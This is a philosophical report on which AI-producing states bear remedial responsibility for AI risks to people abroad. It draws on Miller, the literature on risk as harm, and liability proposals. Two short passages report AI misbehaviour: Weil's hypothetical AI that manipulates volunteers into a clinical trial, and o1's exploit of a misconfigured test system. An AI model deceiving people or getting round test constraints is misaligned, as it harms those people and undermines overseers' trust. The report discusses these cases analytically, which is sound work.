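# Which states owe what when AI endangers foreigners: causation, capacity and benefit as grounds of remedial responsibility

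## What does it mean to be responsible for putting a bad situation right?

A few states host the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while people everywhere live with the risks. Philosophers call a special duty to put a bad situation right "remedial responsibility". They have discussed it mostly in relation to world poverty and climate change, asking which countries owe something to people abroad, and on what ground. The same question arises when AI developed in one country endangers people in another. Almost none of this literature was written with AI in mind, so applying it to AI mostly means drawing inferences that the philosophers have not argued for themselves.

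Production of AI models is heavily concentrated. VnEconomy's *Các mô hình AI trên thế giới* gives figures from the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, which used data that the research organisation Epoch AI had gathered up to May 2026. The United States accounted for 50% of AI models, China for 24%, the United Kingdom for 5.2% and Canada for 3.1%, with no other economy above 2.3%. This count gives minor and leading models equal weight, and the American share is larger among the leading ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, scored 65 points in late 2026 to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and the American companies OpenAI, Google and Meta came in between.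 The most capable models aren't always the most used. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* relays figures for OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. In the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, Chinese laboratories' models generated 73% of the text there and American ones 19%.

Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, counts 193 countries that have no frontier developer (one working at the limit of current capability) to tax or regulate. Their people are still exposed, because AI can strengthen criminals anywhere and cheaper AI-made goods and services put pressure on their exporters. Leicht worries mainly about lasting economic and strategic decline and assumes rapid AI progress without defending that assumption, but the point about exposure requires a much weaker one. In this report, an AI-producing state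 is one where public bodies or private firms develop the most capable systems, and an exposed state is one whose people bear risk from those systems but which has no developer of them to tax or regulate.

### Four kinds of responsibility

David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, set out his account of remedial responsibility in "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001) and expanded it in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He defines remedial responsibility for a bad situation as a special obligation to put it right. The obligation is special because it falls on a particular agent, alone or with others, rather than equally on everyone. A duty on all of humanity would achieve little because, as Miller observed in *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008), each person could then leave the work to somebody else.

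The situation must also be one in which it would be morally unacceptable simply to leave the people concerned in their condition, a test that Brooks quotes from Miller in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop across the street has suffered a real loss, but nobody owes him a remedy. Whether a danger that has not yet hurt anyone passes the test is a separate question.

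Remedial responsibility concerns what someone must do now to put a bad situation right. *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (Dzah 2017), a master's thesis on Miller's theory, sets out how Miller distinguishes it from three other kinds of responsibility, all of which concern how the situation came about. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one could have foreseen or avoided it. An agent has outcome responsibility when we can properly credit or debit it with the results of what it did, even if it is not to blame. Moral responsibility means being open to blame, which requires that the agent knew, or should have known, that the action was harmful.

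A small accident shows how different people can be responsible in different ways. Ana faints at the side of a narrow lane and falls into the road. Ben, who is driving a badly hurt stranger to hospital, swerves to avoid her and knocks down part of an old man's garden wall. Ben is in the lane only because Carla has blocked the main road with her lorry to spite a neighbour, knowing that cars would have to squeeze past the wall. With the wall broken, the bank of earth behind it will slide into the old man's kitchen by morning. Only Dev, a mason who lives next door, is near enough and skilled enough to shore it up.

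Ana is only causally responsible, since she did not act. Ben chose to swerve and broke the wall as a result, so he has outcome responsibility, though he behaved well. Carla is to blame, so she also has outcome responsibility, which Miller treats as a precondition of blame. Dev, who had no part in the accident, has the remedial duty tonight. Next week that may change, and Dev could fairly bill Carla or Ben.

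Miller is not quite consistent about foresight. In the 2007 book, as Dzah reports it, people have outcome responsibility for consequences that a reasonable person would have foreseen. In the 2008 lectures, Miller says that a polluter who pours waste into a river must repair the damage or pay compensation even if nobody could have predicted it. He allows for exceptions, for example where the causal link is very indirect or where the polluting process also brought large benefits to the wider community. Miller does not discuss AI, but the difference between his two versions matters a good deal there, because developers often find out what a system can do only after they have built it.

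He also separates identifying responsibility from assigning it. Identifying who is responsible means finding out who meets the conditions, and the answer can be wrong. Assigning responsibility means deciding who will bear a burden, a decision that can be justified or unjustified but not mistaken in that sense. Dzah illustrates this with children left at home. The six-year-old scattered his toys over the living room, and anyone can identify him as the one who made the mess. The parents may still be justified in telling his fifteen-year-old sister to clear it up, if they had put her in charge. A treaty that shared out the costs of making AI safer would assign responsibility in this way, and governments could have good reasons to agree on one before they had settled who caused what.

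### Six connections

Miller starts from the conviction, which Brooks quotes, that suffering that someone could relieve is morally intolerable, so we must hold somebody responsible for relieving it. To identify who that is, he proposes the connection theory, under which remedial responsibility falls on those connected to the people in trouble in at least one of several ways.

Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, adapts an example of Miller's. One of a team of mountaineers is injured, and somebody must help him down the mountain. Collins uses the scene for three of the connections, and with a few added details it will take all six on Miller's list:

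- Moral responsibility: a teammate who knew that the rope was frayed and gave it to him anyway should help, because the fall was her fault.
- Outcome responsibility: a teammate who sensibly chose a steeper route to get ahead of a storm should help, because the fall came of his decision even though he made it well.
- Causal responsibility: a teammate who slipped on hidden ice and knocked the man over should help, because she was part of what injured him, though she decided nothing.
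- Benefit: a teammate who now gets the injured man's place in the summit party should help, because he gains from the accident.
- Capacity: the strongest climber should help, because she is the one who can carry him.
- Community: his closest friend on the team should help, because of the tie between them.

The connection that matters most depends on the case. Collins suggests that the strongest climber should go with the man if he cannot walk, but that perhaps his friend should go if he has only a sprain. One person can also have several connections to him. A strong teammate who caused the fall and is also the man's sister has three reasons to go, and they add up. Miller offers no formula for weighing the connections against one another.

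An agent can owe a remedy without having done wrong. *Remedial Responsibility for Severe Poverty*, an article on duties of assistance, describes three situations in which one agent comes to owe a remedy to another. The agent may have caused the poverty when it could have foreseen and avoided doing so. The poverty may have come from forces beyond anyone's control, such as a natural disaster. Or the agent who originally had the duty may have failed to carry it out, so that it passes to someone else. The article does not discuss AI, but the third situation could arise there if an AI-producing state ignored a danger from its own companies and other governments had to decide whether the duty had passed to them.

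### Can a state owe anything?

A mountaineer can plainly have duties, but it is less obvious that a state such as the United States or China can. Miller starts with states for the practical reason that only they can coordinate what millions of people do. If an international body tried to set an emissions target for every person on earth, everyone would have an incentive to exceed it and nobody would have the power to stop them. He therefore proposes that an agreement distribute the costs among states, and that each state distribute its share among its own citizens through taxes on industry, personal carbon budgets or other policies it chooses. He also prefers this arrangement on principle, because it interferes less with national self-determination.

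The practical reason also applies fairly easily to AI. Leicht points out that the US government could tax or even expropriate the leading laboratories. According to Leicht, it intervened in 2026 when Anthropic planned to widen access to one of its models, and its later use of export controls against the company cut off global access to another. A government that can do this could presumably also impose safety requirements.

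An agent with duties needs more than power over events, since a dam has power over the valley below it but has no duties to the people there. Collins reports a growing consensus among philosophers that states are corporate moral agents, which consist of their members but can have duties of their own. States have clear rules of membership, reach decisions through procedures that differ from the way any single member decides, and act on those decisions through people whom the procedures authorise. Collins assumes this view rather than defending it. The political theorist Anna Stilz defends it in an argument that Dzah summarises. We hold a person responsible for a harm if she intended the act, could grasp moral reasons, had control over what she did and acted without duress. Stilz argues that a state can meet these conditions because its legislature, executive and courts allow it to consider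 reasons and revise its intentions.

Stilz also uses a case to show that adding up the responsibility of individuals does not always account for all of it. On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand flight crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people aboard. An inquiry found that the main cause was the company's poor organisation, which had led to a faulty computer flight plan. Several employees contributed, but none of them could reasonably have foreseen a disaster from their own actions alone. If only individuals can be responsible, much of the responsibility for those deaths belongs to nobody. It is more natural to say that it belongs to the airline.

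Miller extends responsibility from states to the nations behind them, partly because revolutions replace regimes and borders move. He asks, for example, whether the present German state should answer for pollution from heavy industry in the former East Germany. A state also has no resources apart from those of the people it governs, so they pay whatever it pays, even if they live under a dictatorship and never had any control over policy. Brooks quotes Miller as defining a nation by a common identity, with shared cultural values and attachment to a territory, and by the aspiration to political self-determination. Nations outlast regimes, and their members inherit wealth and institutions from earlier generations. Miller thinks that those who claim this inheritance must also accept the burdens that come with it, such as responsibility for damage to outsiders.

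That argument is strongest when the harm is old. Miller was writing about greenhouse gases from a century or more of industry, whose original emitters are mostly dead. Advanced AI is recent, and the firms that build it and the governments that oversee them can still answer for what they do, so the state seems the better candidate, at least for now. Dzah also prefers to speak of nation-states, but because states and nations coincide in most of the cases that matter. Brooks thinks Miller's focus is too narrow. Organised religions such as the Roman Catholic Church also have a shared identity and act across borders, so he sees no reason why they should not have remedial responsibilities too. Likewise, a state's duty need not exclude a separate duty on an AI company.

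Whichever collective one chooses, Miller has to explain why members who did nothing or who objected share responsibility. He offers two models. The first is the like-minded group, and his example is a mob that rampages through a neighbourhood. Some people loot, some shout threats, and others only run along and add to the excitement, but all of them share responsibility for the damage. The second is the cooperative practice. In his example, the employees who control a firm vote to keep a cheap process that puts chemicals into a river. The minority who voted for a cleaner process must still pay their share of the clean-up, because they draw the same income from the firm and had a fair chance to influence its decision.

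Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, argues that neither of Miller's models works for nations or for any other group. Miller says that because it may be impossible to work out each rioter's share of the damage, we must start by holding the whole mob responsible, in equal shares. Steinhoff replies that if one of two identical twins committed a murder, being unable to learn which one did it would not make both of them murderers. He also rejects Miller's claim that people can become responsible by taking part in a community whose climate of opinion encourages violence, as white Southerners did after the American Civil War. By that standard, he argues, a civil-rights protester would share responsibility for a murder by the Ku Klux Klan if the protests had helped to provoke it.

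Steinhoff argues against the cooperative practice with two everyday cases. In the first, a passenger gives a taxi driver directions and both gain from the trip, but the driver runs over a pedestrian while looking at something on the pavement. Steinhoff holds that the passenger owes the pedestrian nothing. In the second, Wong enjoys his Sunday club, but another member, Lee, keeps starting fights in bars. Wong has voted to expel Lee, and the majority has always outvoted him. Surely Lee alone should pay for the injuries. Steinhoff concludes that only individuals bear responsibility, so a citizen who votes for a crime is liable for it and one who votes against it is not.

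Other critics make narrower objections. Roland Pierik, whose objection Dzah adopts, imagines students who march peacefully against a cut in student loans until an insulting poster provokes a few of them to throw stones. Agreeing about the loans hardly makes all the marchers responsible for the stones. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, argues that like-mindedness becomes too vague to explain anything when the idea is extended from a small group to a whole nation.

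These objections seriously weaken the like-minded group model, and it is hard to see how that model could apply to a country of several hundred million people who disagree about AI. They have less force against the example of the firm. Its pollution is a by-product of the process that pays every worker, and the workers voted on that process, whereas the taxi accident and the bar fights come from one person's lapse. A closer test would be a case in which the shared activity itself does the harm and everybody lives off the proceeds. In that case, it is harder to argue that the dissenters owe nothing.

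Another reply to Steinhoff does not depend on saving either model. His examples test whether one member is liable for what other members did, but a state can owe a duty without any such liability. Stilz, again in Dzah's summary, distinguishes blame-responsibility, which involves moral fault, from task-responsibility, the duty to repair a situation that one may not have caused. A state may be to blame for a harm while its citizens at most share the task of repairing it. Taxpayers likewise help to repay public debt taken on when they were children, and nobody thinks them guilty of the borrowing. Steinhoff would object that the state cannot be responsible in the first place, but he would then have to explain cases like the Erebus crash. He also accepts that a person can owe compensation for damage without having done wrong, so he cannot hold that every duty to pay implies guilt.

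The reply makes blameless people pay, a problem Collins takes seriously. She imagines five teenagers who do odd jobs together. Tim is chatting instead of watching his feet and loses his grip on a bookcase, which slides downstairs and breaks a child's foot. The group owes the child a remedy. But if that duty rests purely on wrongdoing, and only Tim was careless, then Tim should pay the medical bill and Dawn, who took every precaution, should not. Collins proposes the same rule for states. A state would first divide the cost among the grounds of its duty, according to their weight, and then divide each part among its members according to how far that ground applies to them. If a ground applies to no living member, as when the state did wrong generations ago, other grounds such as benefit or capacity can cover that part under certain conditions.

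Collins does not discuss AI, but under her rule an AI-producing state could owe protection to people abroad. It could charge much of the cost to the companies and investors whose decisions and profits created that duty, and far less to a nurse who had no say in those decisions.

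## Can a danger that has not yet done harm call for a remedy?

Under Miller's test, a situation calls for a remedy if it would be morally unacceptable to leave people in it. The theory was developed around people who are already poor or hurt. Most of the people whom advanced AI endangers have not yet been harmed, and many never will be. If a situation becomes unacceptable only when somebody suffers, an AI-producing state owes them nothing until disaster strikes, and by then it may be unable to provide a useful remedy.

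The example of the injured mountaineer suggests that a danger can call for a remedy before it does harm. Suppose he has not fallen and is still climbing on the frayed rope. The teammate who gave it to him obviously has a duty to warn him and replace it before it breaks. It is harder to say what is already wrong with his situation, and whether she would owe him anything if he reached the top unhurt.

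### Is being at risk a harm in itself?

*‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) begins with a woman, Target, whose housemate, Shooter, plays one round of Russian roulette on her while she sleeps. The gun doesn't fire, and Shooter never does it again. Target may be frightened if she hears about it later, but Bowen sets that fear aside to look at the risk alone. Nearly everyone would agree that Shooter did something wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether she made Target worse off.

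Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that people in Target's position are worse off because they want to be free from danger, and on one view of wellbeing a life goes worse when such wants go unmet. Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, objects that people can want almost anything, including danger, so a risk would harm only those who minded it. According to Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017), Perry allows that imposing a risk may be wrong but denies that it can be a harm. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can accept Perry's point, since anyone who ties wellbeing to people's wants must grant that it varies with them. He objects instead that we want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid injury. Someone who hopes for snow so that he can ski gains nothing from a snowfall if he stays at home. Similarly, Target loses nothing from a risk that never leads to injury.

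John Oberdiek argues that a risk harms people by reducing their autonomy. It works like a trap on a path, which takes away the safe option of walking there even if nobody steps on it. This fits some AI dangers quite well, though Oberdiek was not writing about them. If AI makes attacks on hospitals and power grids cheap, a country that can no longer safely connect them to the internet has fewer options, even in a year when no attack comes. But the account has trouble with Target, who was asleep and had no choices to make. Bowen also points out that a baby has no autonomy to lose, and playing roulette with a baby is surely no better than playing it with an adult.

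Placani prefers to explain the harm as damage to dignity. A woman whom a gunman has just missed would probably object to the attempt to kill her rather than to any loss of options. By making her a target, he denied her equal standing, whether or not the bullet hit. Placani claims this only for risks that someone imposes intentionally, without consent and with the aim of doing harm. She thinks reckless or negligent risks may sometimes damage dignity too, but doesn't work out which. Her argument would therefore cover a state that prepares an AI-assisted attack on a foreign power grid, but not yet a company that is too hasty in trying to build a useful product.

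Bowen also objects that all these accounts give implausible totals when the risked harm occurs. Suppose two people receive the same electric shock, which counts as a harm of 100. The first had faced a 50% chance of it and the second a 25% chance. If risk is a harm in proportion to its size, the first has suffered 150 in total and the second 125, although both received the same shock. Finkelstein replies that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both have suffered 100. But then the shock itself made the first person worse off by only 50 and the second by 75, which Bowen finds even less plausible.

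The idea that risk is a harm still has defenders. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends an account like Finkelstein's but concedes that the dominant view is against it. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers an objection from Rowe, who imagines a lottery machine with 20 balls that will shoot Adam if number 13 comes up. Rowe argues that if a perfect predictor knew that 13 would not come up, Adam's guardian would pay nothing to remove the risk, so the risk itself does Adam no harm. Stefánsson replies that if anyone could know this, Adam was never at risk, and if nobody could, Rowe has given no reason why the guardian should refuse to pay. Nobody can predict AI accidents with certainty, so the government of an exposed state, like the guardian, has good reason to pay for a lower risk. That doesn't quite prove that the risk is itself a harm, since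 the government could be paying only to avoid the injury.

Whether risk is itself a harm makes little difference to the duty to reduce a danger. Bowen denies that it is, but still assumes that what Shooter did matters morally. A review of Oberdiek in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, adds that imposing a risk, if wrong, is wrong whether or not an injury follows. It would be wrong to leave people in serious danger that somebody could remove, so their situation can pass Miller's test even before they are injured.

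Whether risk is itself a harm matters more once the danger has passed. If it is, the mountaineer who reaches the top unhurt could still claim a remedy for the risk of the climb. The law mostly rejects such claims. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023; a different Perry) note that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

### Risks that run both ways

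If it were always wrong to impose a risk on others, driving to work would be wrong. Exempting risks below some probability could avoid this result, but *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, argues that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a limit, and that it would be implausible to set one without considering the activity's benefits.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people involved in a risky decision into those who are exposed, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have several of these roles. Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right gives way if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic comes fairly close to such a system, because most people who face its dangers also travel by road and can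 vote on the speed limits. People in states exposed to AI risks also benefit from AI, for example through cheap translation or medical advice, but the system is much harder to call equitable when they have no say in how much risk the developers may take.

In 1972, the American legal scholar George Fletcher offered another way to separate ordinary risks from objectionable ones. Two aeroplanes flying close together pose about the same risk to each other, so the risk is reciprocal. A plane also endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot, so that risk is non-reciprocal. Fletcher argued that victims should be compensated for injuries from non-reciprocal risks even if whoever imposed the risk took care. Hurd's *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003) offers what she calls a critical celebration of the theory.

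Fletcher was writing about private injuries, so applying his distinction to states is an inference. To apply it, we have to ask whether exposed states impose a comparable risk in return. A few do, such as Pakistan, which has no leading AI developer but has nuclear weapons that could kill millions of people abroad. A country that is slow to detect a new disease can also endanger the whole world, but AI-producing states can make the same mistake, so this risk doesn't offset the one from AI. Greenhouse gases make the imbalance worse for most poor countries, because the United States and China are the two largest emitters. Criminals in an exposed state may also use an AI model against people in the country that built it. Their government should try to stop them, although the developer supplied part of the danger.

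Countries such as Uruguay and Kenya face risk from advanced AI but impose almost no such risk on others. The risk between the United States and China is more nearly reciprocal, since each endangers the other by hurrying. Each might therefore have a weaker complaint against the other, but this does not weaken the complaint of third countries, which face risk from both, like people living under the paths of two planes.

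### A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe

Suppose that an AI project adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill 5 million people in a foreign country of 50 million. The expected number of deaths is 5,000, although most probably nobody will die. If everyone there is equally at risk, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying because of the project.

A chance of 1 in 10,000 sounds like something people accept without much thought, while 5,000 deaths sounds like an atrocity, so people may pick whichever figure suits their case. The individual figure leaves out that the deaths would come together. Losing a tenth of the population at once would wreck much of what the survivors depend on, whereas 5,000 separate deaths over many years would not. The individual figure also leaves out other projects. If ten independent projects each carried the same risk of catastrophe, the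 chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1%, and with a hundred it would be about 9.5%. A rule that permits one such project because its risk is small will permit the others too.

The estimate may also be wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose we are 95% confident in the figure of 1 in 1,000 but think there is a 5% chance that the true figure is 1 in 50. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.00195, and the expected deaths nearly double, from 5,000 to 9,750.

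The first duty of the project's home state is to find out what would reduce the risk. Suppose that spending 2 billion dollars on testing and security would cut it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, preventing 4,000 expected deaths at a cost of 500,000 dollars each. If the government would require this to protect its own citizens, it can hardly refuse to do so just because the people in danger live abroad. A state may perhaps favour its own people when it decides whom to help, but that doesn't entitle it to endanger others. This assumes that the project raises the chance of catastrophe, which can be hard to establish with AI.

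### Why paying afterwards fails

The state might offer to let the project go ahead as planned and make the firm pay if anything goes wrong. At 2 million dollars for each death, 5 million deaths would come to 10 trillion dollars, excluding damage to property. A firm worth 1 trillion dollars could pay a tenth of that before it went bankrupt, and the dead could not receive any of it. In a worldwide catastrophe, there might be no court left to award damages and nobody left to pay or collect them.

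The prospect of paying for harm afterwards is also a weak reason to prevent it. Suppose a firm worth 1 trillion dollars runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a 10 trillion dollar loss. The expected loss is 10 billion dollars, but the firm's own expected loss is only 1 billion, because it can lose no more than it is worth. If it considered only its finances, it would refuse to spend 5 billion dollars on a safety measure that removed the risk, even though the measure would prevent twice that much in expected losses.

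Weil, an American law professor, tries to solve this in *Your AI Breaks It?* with damages that reflect the catastrophe a developer risked as well as the harm it did. He first wants courts to apply strict liability, under which someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries that result even if he was careful. Weil thinks negligence law is not enough, because it requires a victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions, and nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough. He also criticises a proposal Anthropic made to California legislators, which favoured holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes over enforcing rules before any harm, because nobody could sue over human extinction.

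Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them. But it has also learned that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. Weil would have the court add a sum for that larger, uninsurable risk.

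The method depends on how often near misses happen. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, damages of 10 billion dollars each would cover a loss of 10 trillion. If there are only ten, each award would have to be 1 trillion dollars, the entire value of the firm. With five, taking everything the firm had each time would cover only half the loss. Weil says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Courts would also need a way to estimate the size of the uninsurable risk.

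Weil's proposal is even weaker across borders. Developers might move to countries with milder rules. A country with strict liability could still hold a foreign developer liable for injuries on its territory, but it may have trouble collecting if the developer has few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. If a government caused the harm, sovereign immunity would generally protect it, and officials tend to respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages. Most exposed states have little leverage over developers or the governments behind them. Another problem, which Weil doesn't raise, is that punitive damages would normally go to the person who sued. If a near miss in California revealed a danger to people in Kenya, the damages might make the developer more careful, but they wouldn't pay for any protection in Kenya.

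### Can a state pay for the right to endanger others?

A state that owes a remedy for a danger of this size must therefore provide most of it in advance. It has to reduce the risk, protect the people who remain exposed and set money aside in case those efforts fail. In the example, testing and security cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 5,000. If the state also helps the exposed country strengthen its hospitals and power supply, so that a catastrophe would kill 2 million people instead of 5 million, the measures together reduce expected deaths from 5,000 to 400. At 2 million dollars per death, the expected compensation is 800 million dollars. A fund of that size would cover almost none of the 4 trillion dollar loss if the catastrophe happened, so states would have to pool their contributions or guarantee the rest.

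Under David McCarthy's risk-liability theory, people are liable for imposing a risk, even before it causes harm. This offers an answer to the objection that nobody should have to pay before doing any damage. Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein have criticised closely related ideas as incompatible with central features of negligence law. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, argue that these criticisms fail against McCarthy's version.

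Whether a state that has done all this may go ahead with the project is a separate question. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* notes that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought risk posed "serious" problems for any theory of natural rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considered three rules for actions that might violate someone's rights. We could forbid them, permit them if the agent compensates those whose rights it actually violates, or permit them if it compensates everyone it puts at risk. The second rule fails here because the agent could not pay. An AI-producing state that paid in advance would come close to following the third.

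Nozick saw two problems with letting people violate rights so long as they compensate their victims. People may still live in fear of an injury even if they know they will be compensated. And full compensation only brings the victim back to where she was, so whoever wronged her keeps all the gain. If he had needed her agreement, she could have bargained for a share. An exposed country that received exactly enough to cover its risk would likewise be no better off, while the project's profits went to the firm and its home state.

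Some philosophers of climate change are more willing to treat payment as enough. Mintz-Woo's *Compensation Duties* sets out a principle on which emitting greenhouse gases is wrong only if the emitter fails to make transfers that address the resulting harms and benefits. That seems reasonable when emissions reduce a farmer's harvest, since money can replace what he lost. It is much less convincing for a risk of killing a tenth of a country's people, because no transfer can make up for their deaths.

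The exposed people have not agreed to any of this, either. Shooter would still be wrong to play roulette with her housemate if she left a thousand dollars on the bedside table after each round, even if that sum were more than fair. Placani observes that free and informed consent can remove the wrong in imposing a risk, but money given without asking is no substitute for consent.

Nobody could get the consent of 50 million people one by one, and requiring it would rule out even ordinary activities such as running an airport. Governments regularly accept risks on behalf of their citizens, for example when they let foreign airlines fly over their cities. The government of an exposed state could likewise accept a risk from AI if it knew enough about the danger to judge it and could refuse without losing access to the technology. A dictatorship's agreement would carry less weight. If the exposed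 state has not agreed in this way, a risk as large as the one in the example remains impermissible even when the AI-producing state pays for it. A state that goes ahead anyway still owes the people it endangers all the protection described above.

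## Does causing the danger make a state responsible for dealing with it?

The contribution principle holds that those who contributed to a harm or danger should bear the cost of dealing with it. In environmental policy it is called "polluter pays", and Miller gives two justifications for it. The first is deterrence, since a factory that must pay to clean up a river has a reason to keep its chemicals out of the water. The second, which he thinks may be more fundamental, is that we are agents whose actions change our surroundings, and we should take ownership of those changes. Since we get the benefit when the results are good, we should also pay when they are bad. Miller applies this to groups too, arguing that someone who works hard in a team deserves a share of what it produces, and also owes a share of the cost if the team damages other people's land.

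These justifications don't always support charging the same party. Suppose the surest way to stop the factory polluting the river would be to fine the bank that lends it money, because the bank would then insist on a cleaner process. Deterrence would favour fining the bank, even though it didn't pollute the river. Only the idea of ownership explains why the factory should pay instead. The same idea gives some support to holding a government partly responsible for its AI companies' accidents when it treats their successes as national achievements.

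### Does the state have to be at fault?

Miller's river polluter must put right even damage he couldn't have foreseen. Deterrence can't explain much of this duty, because the prospect of paying won't deter anyone from creating a danger that nobody knows about. At most, it would encourage factories to study their waste more carefully, so the duty must rest mainly on ownership.

Henry Shue, an American philosopher whom Miller cites on the principle, argued in 1999 that people confuse responsibility with punishment when they call it unfair to make a polluter pay for damage he couldn't have avoided. It would be wrong to punish him for that damage, but asking him to pay for the clean-up is not a punishment. Someone also has to bear the loss. If the polluter doesn't pay, the fishermen downstream lose their living, and they had even less to do with the damage than he did.

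This argument is stronger when the clean-up bill is small than when it would ruin the polluter. If the process earned him 5 million dollars and the clean-up costs 50 million, he is almost as much a victim of bad luck as the fishermen are, and it might be fairer for the whole country to share the loss. When the harm was unforeseen, we have a good reason to charge the polluter first, but a much weaker reason to make him pay the full cost.

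Miller's two exceptions also matter for AI. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and discovers after releasing it that it is extremely good at finding security holes. Criminals then use it to shut down hospitals in Peru. One exception covers damage with a very indirect cause, and here the harm occurred because criminals freely chose to misuse the model. The exception would give a stronger excuse to a company that couldn't have foreseen the misuse than to one that could. It would not apply if the company's own AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites and running code) had broken into the hospitals' computers.

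The other exception covers processes that bring large benefits to the wider community. Miller doesn't say whether the victims must share in those benefits. If they don't have to, a factory could poison a village's water and owe nothing, as long as it made the city upstream richer. So the exception is plausible only when the benefits reach the people harmed. If AI endangers people in Peru, cheap medical advice for patients there might count towards the exception, but high salaries in San Francisco would not.

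### When did the dangers of AI become common knowledge?

Fault matters more for blame than for repair, because only an agent that knew or should have known of a harm is to blame for it. Miller holds that the risk of harmful warming from greenhouse gases was common knowledge by about 1985. He says most commentators think climate science had made the link between emissions and warming overwhelmingly probable by the mid-1980s, although the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was still cautious in 1990. Countries that emitted a great deal before about 1985 may owe something for those emissions, but they are not to blame for them.

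A few early warnings don't amount to common knowledge. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal could warm the planet, and nobody blames the Victorians for ignoring him. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we might be unable to stop a machine whose purposes differed from ours, but governments could reasonably have had other priorities. When Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, he was still writing on a personal blog about a technology that didn't exist.

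By the end of 2023, it had become much harder for states to plead ignorance of the dangers of AI. In May of that year, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In November, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Its signatories, which include the United States and China, can hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger after that.

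But the evidence of danger from AI in November 2023 was weaker than the evidence of warming in 1985. By 1985, on Miller's account, scientists had good evidence that emissions would cause warming. The Bletchley signatories agreed only that a catastrophe was possible, and some leading researchers still think it very unlikely. After 2023, governments knew only that the possibility was serious enough to investigate. A state that investigated carefully and reached a reasonable but mistaken conclusion might still have an excuse, but one that never investigated would be ignorant through its own neglect, which "should have known" is meant to rule out as an excuse.

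Different dangers also become foreseeable at different times. In September 2024, OpenAI published a safety report on its o1 model that described a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the testing system and used it to get the answer another way. Although the episode stayed inside the test, developers from then on had public evidence that a model might get round an obstacle in ways nobody had planned. It would be unreasonable to expect the same foresight about a danger that no one had yet observed or predicted.

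Once the danger is known, a state can be to blame for adding to it or for doing nothing about what it did earlier. Miller imagines that his grandfather stole a picture from your grandfather and that it still hangs in Miller's hall. Miller isn't to blame for the theft, but if he knows about it and keeps the picture, he perpetuates the injustice. Likewise, a state that innocently let its companies release a dangerous system would be to blame if it learned of the danger and left the system as it was.

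Ignorance is a much weaker excuse with AI than with climate change. Industrial countries had been burning coal for well over a century by 1985. OpenAI released GPT-4 only in March 2023, and companies have built all of today's leading systems since the Bletchley Declaration.

### What if nobody can prove who contributed?

It is often unclear whether a given AI system has added to a danger at all. *Applying the contribution principle* (Barry 2005) addresses the same kind of uncertainty about severe deprivation abroad. Courts handle uncertainty with rules on the burden of proof (which side must prove its case), the standard of proof (how sure the court must be) and admissible evidence (what the court may consider). Barry argues that moral judgements about responsibility need such rules too, but very different ones. Courts have strong reasons to avoid holding an innocent party liable, but when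 people are acutely deprived, he thinks we should be willing to err in their favour. Even agents who only suspect that they may have contributed substantially must then try to help.

Barry writes about deprivation, not AI, so this application is an inference. Suppose a company releases a model that anyone can download, and scientists disagree about whether it helps amateurs make a dangerous virus. Some say it explains steps that used to require an expert. Others say the information was already in textbooks and the difficult part is the laboratory work. Ghana asks the company's home state for 20 million dollars to improve its monitoring of new diseases.

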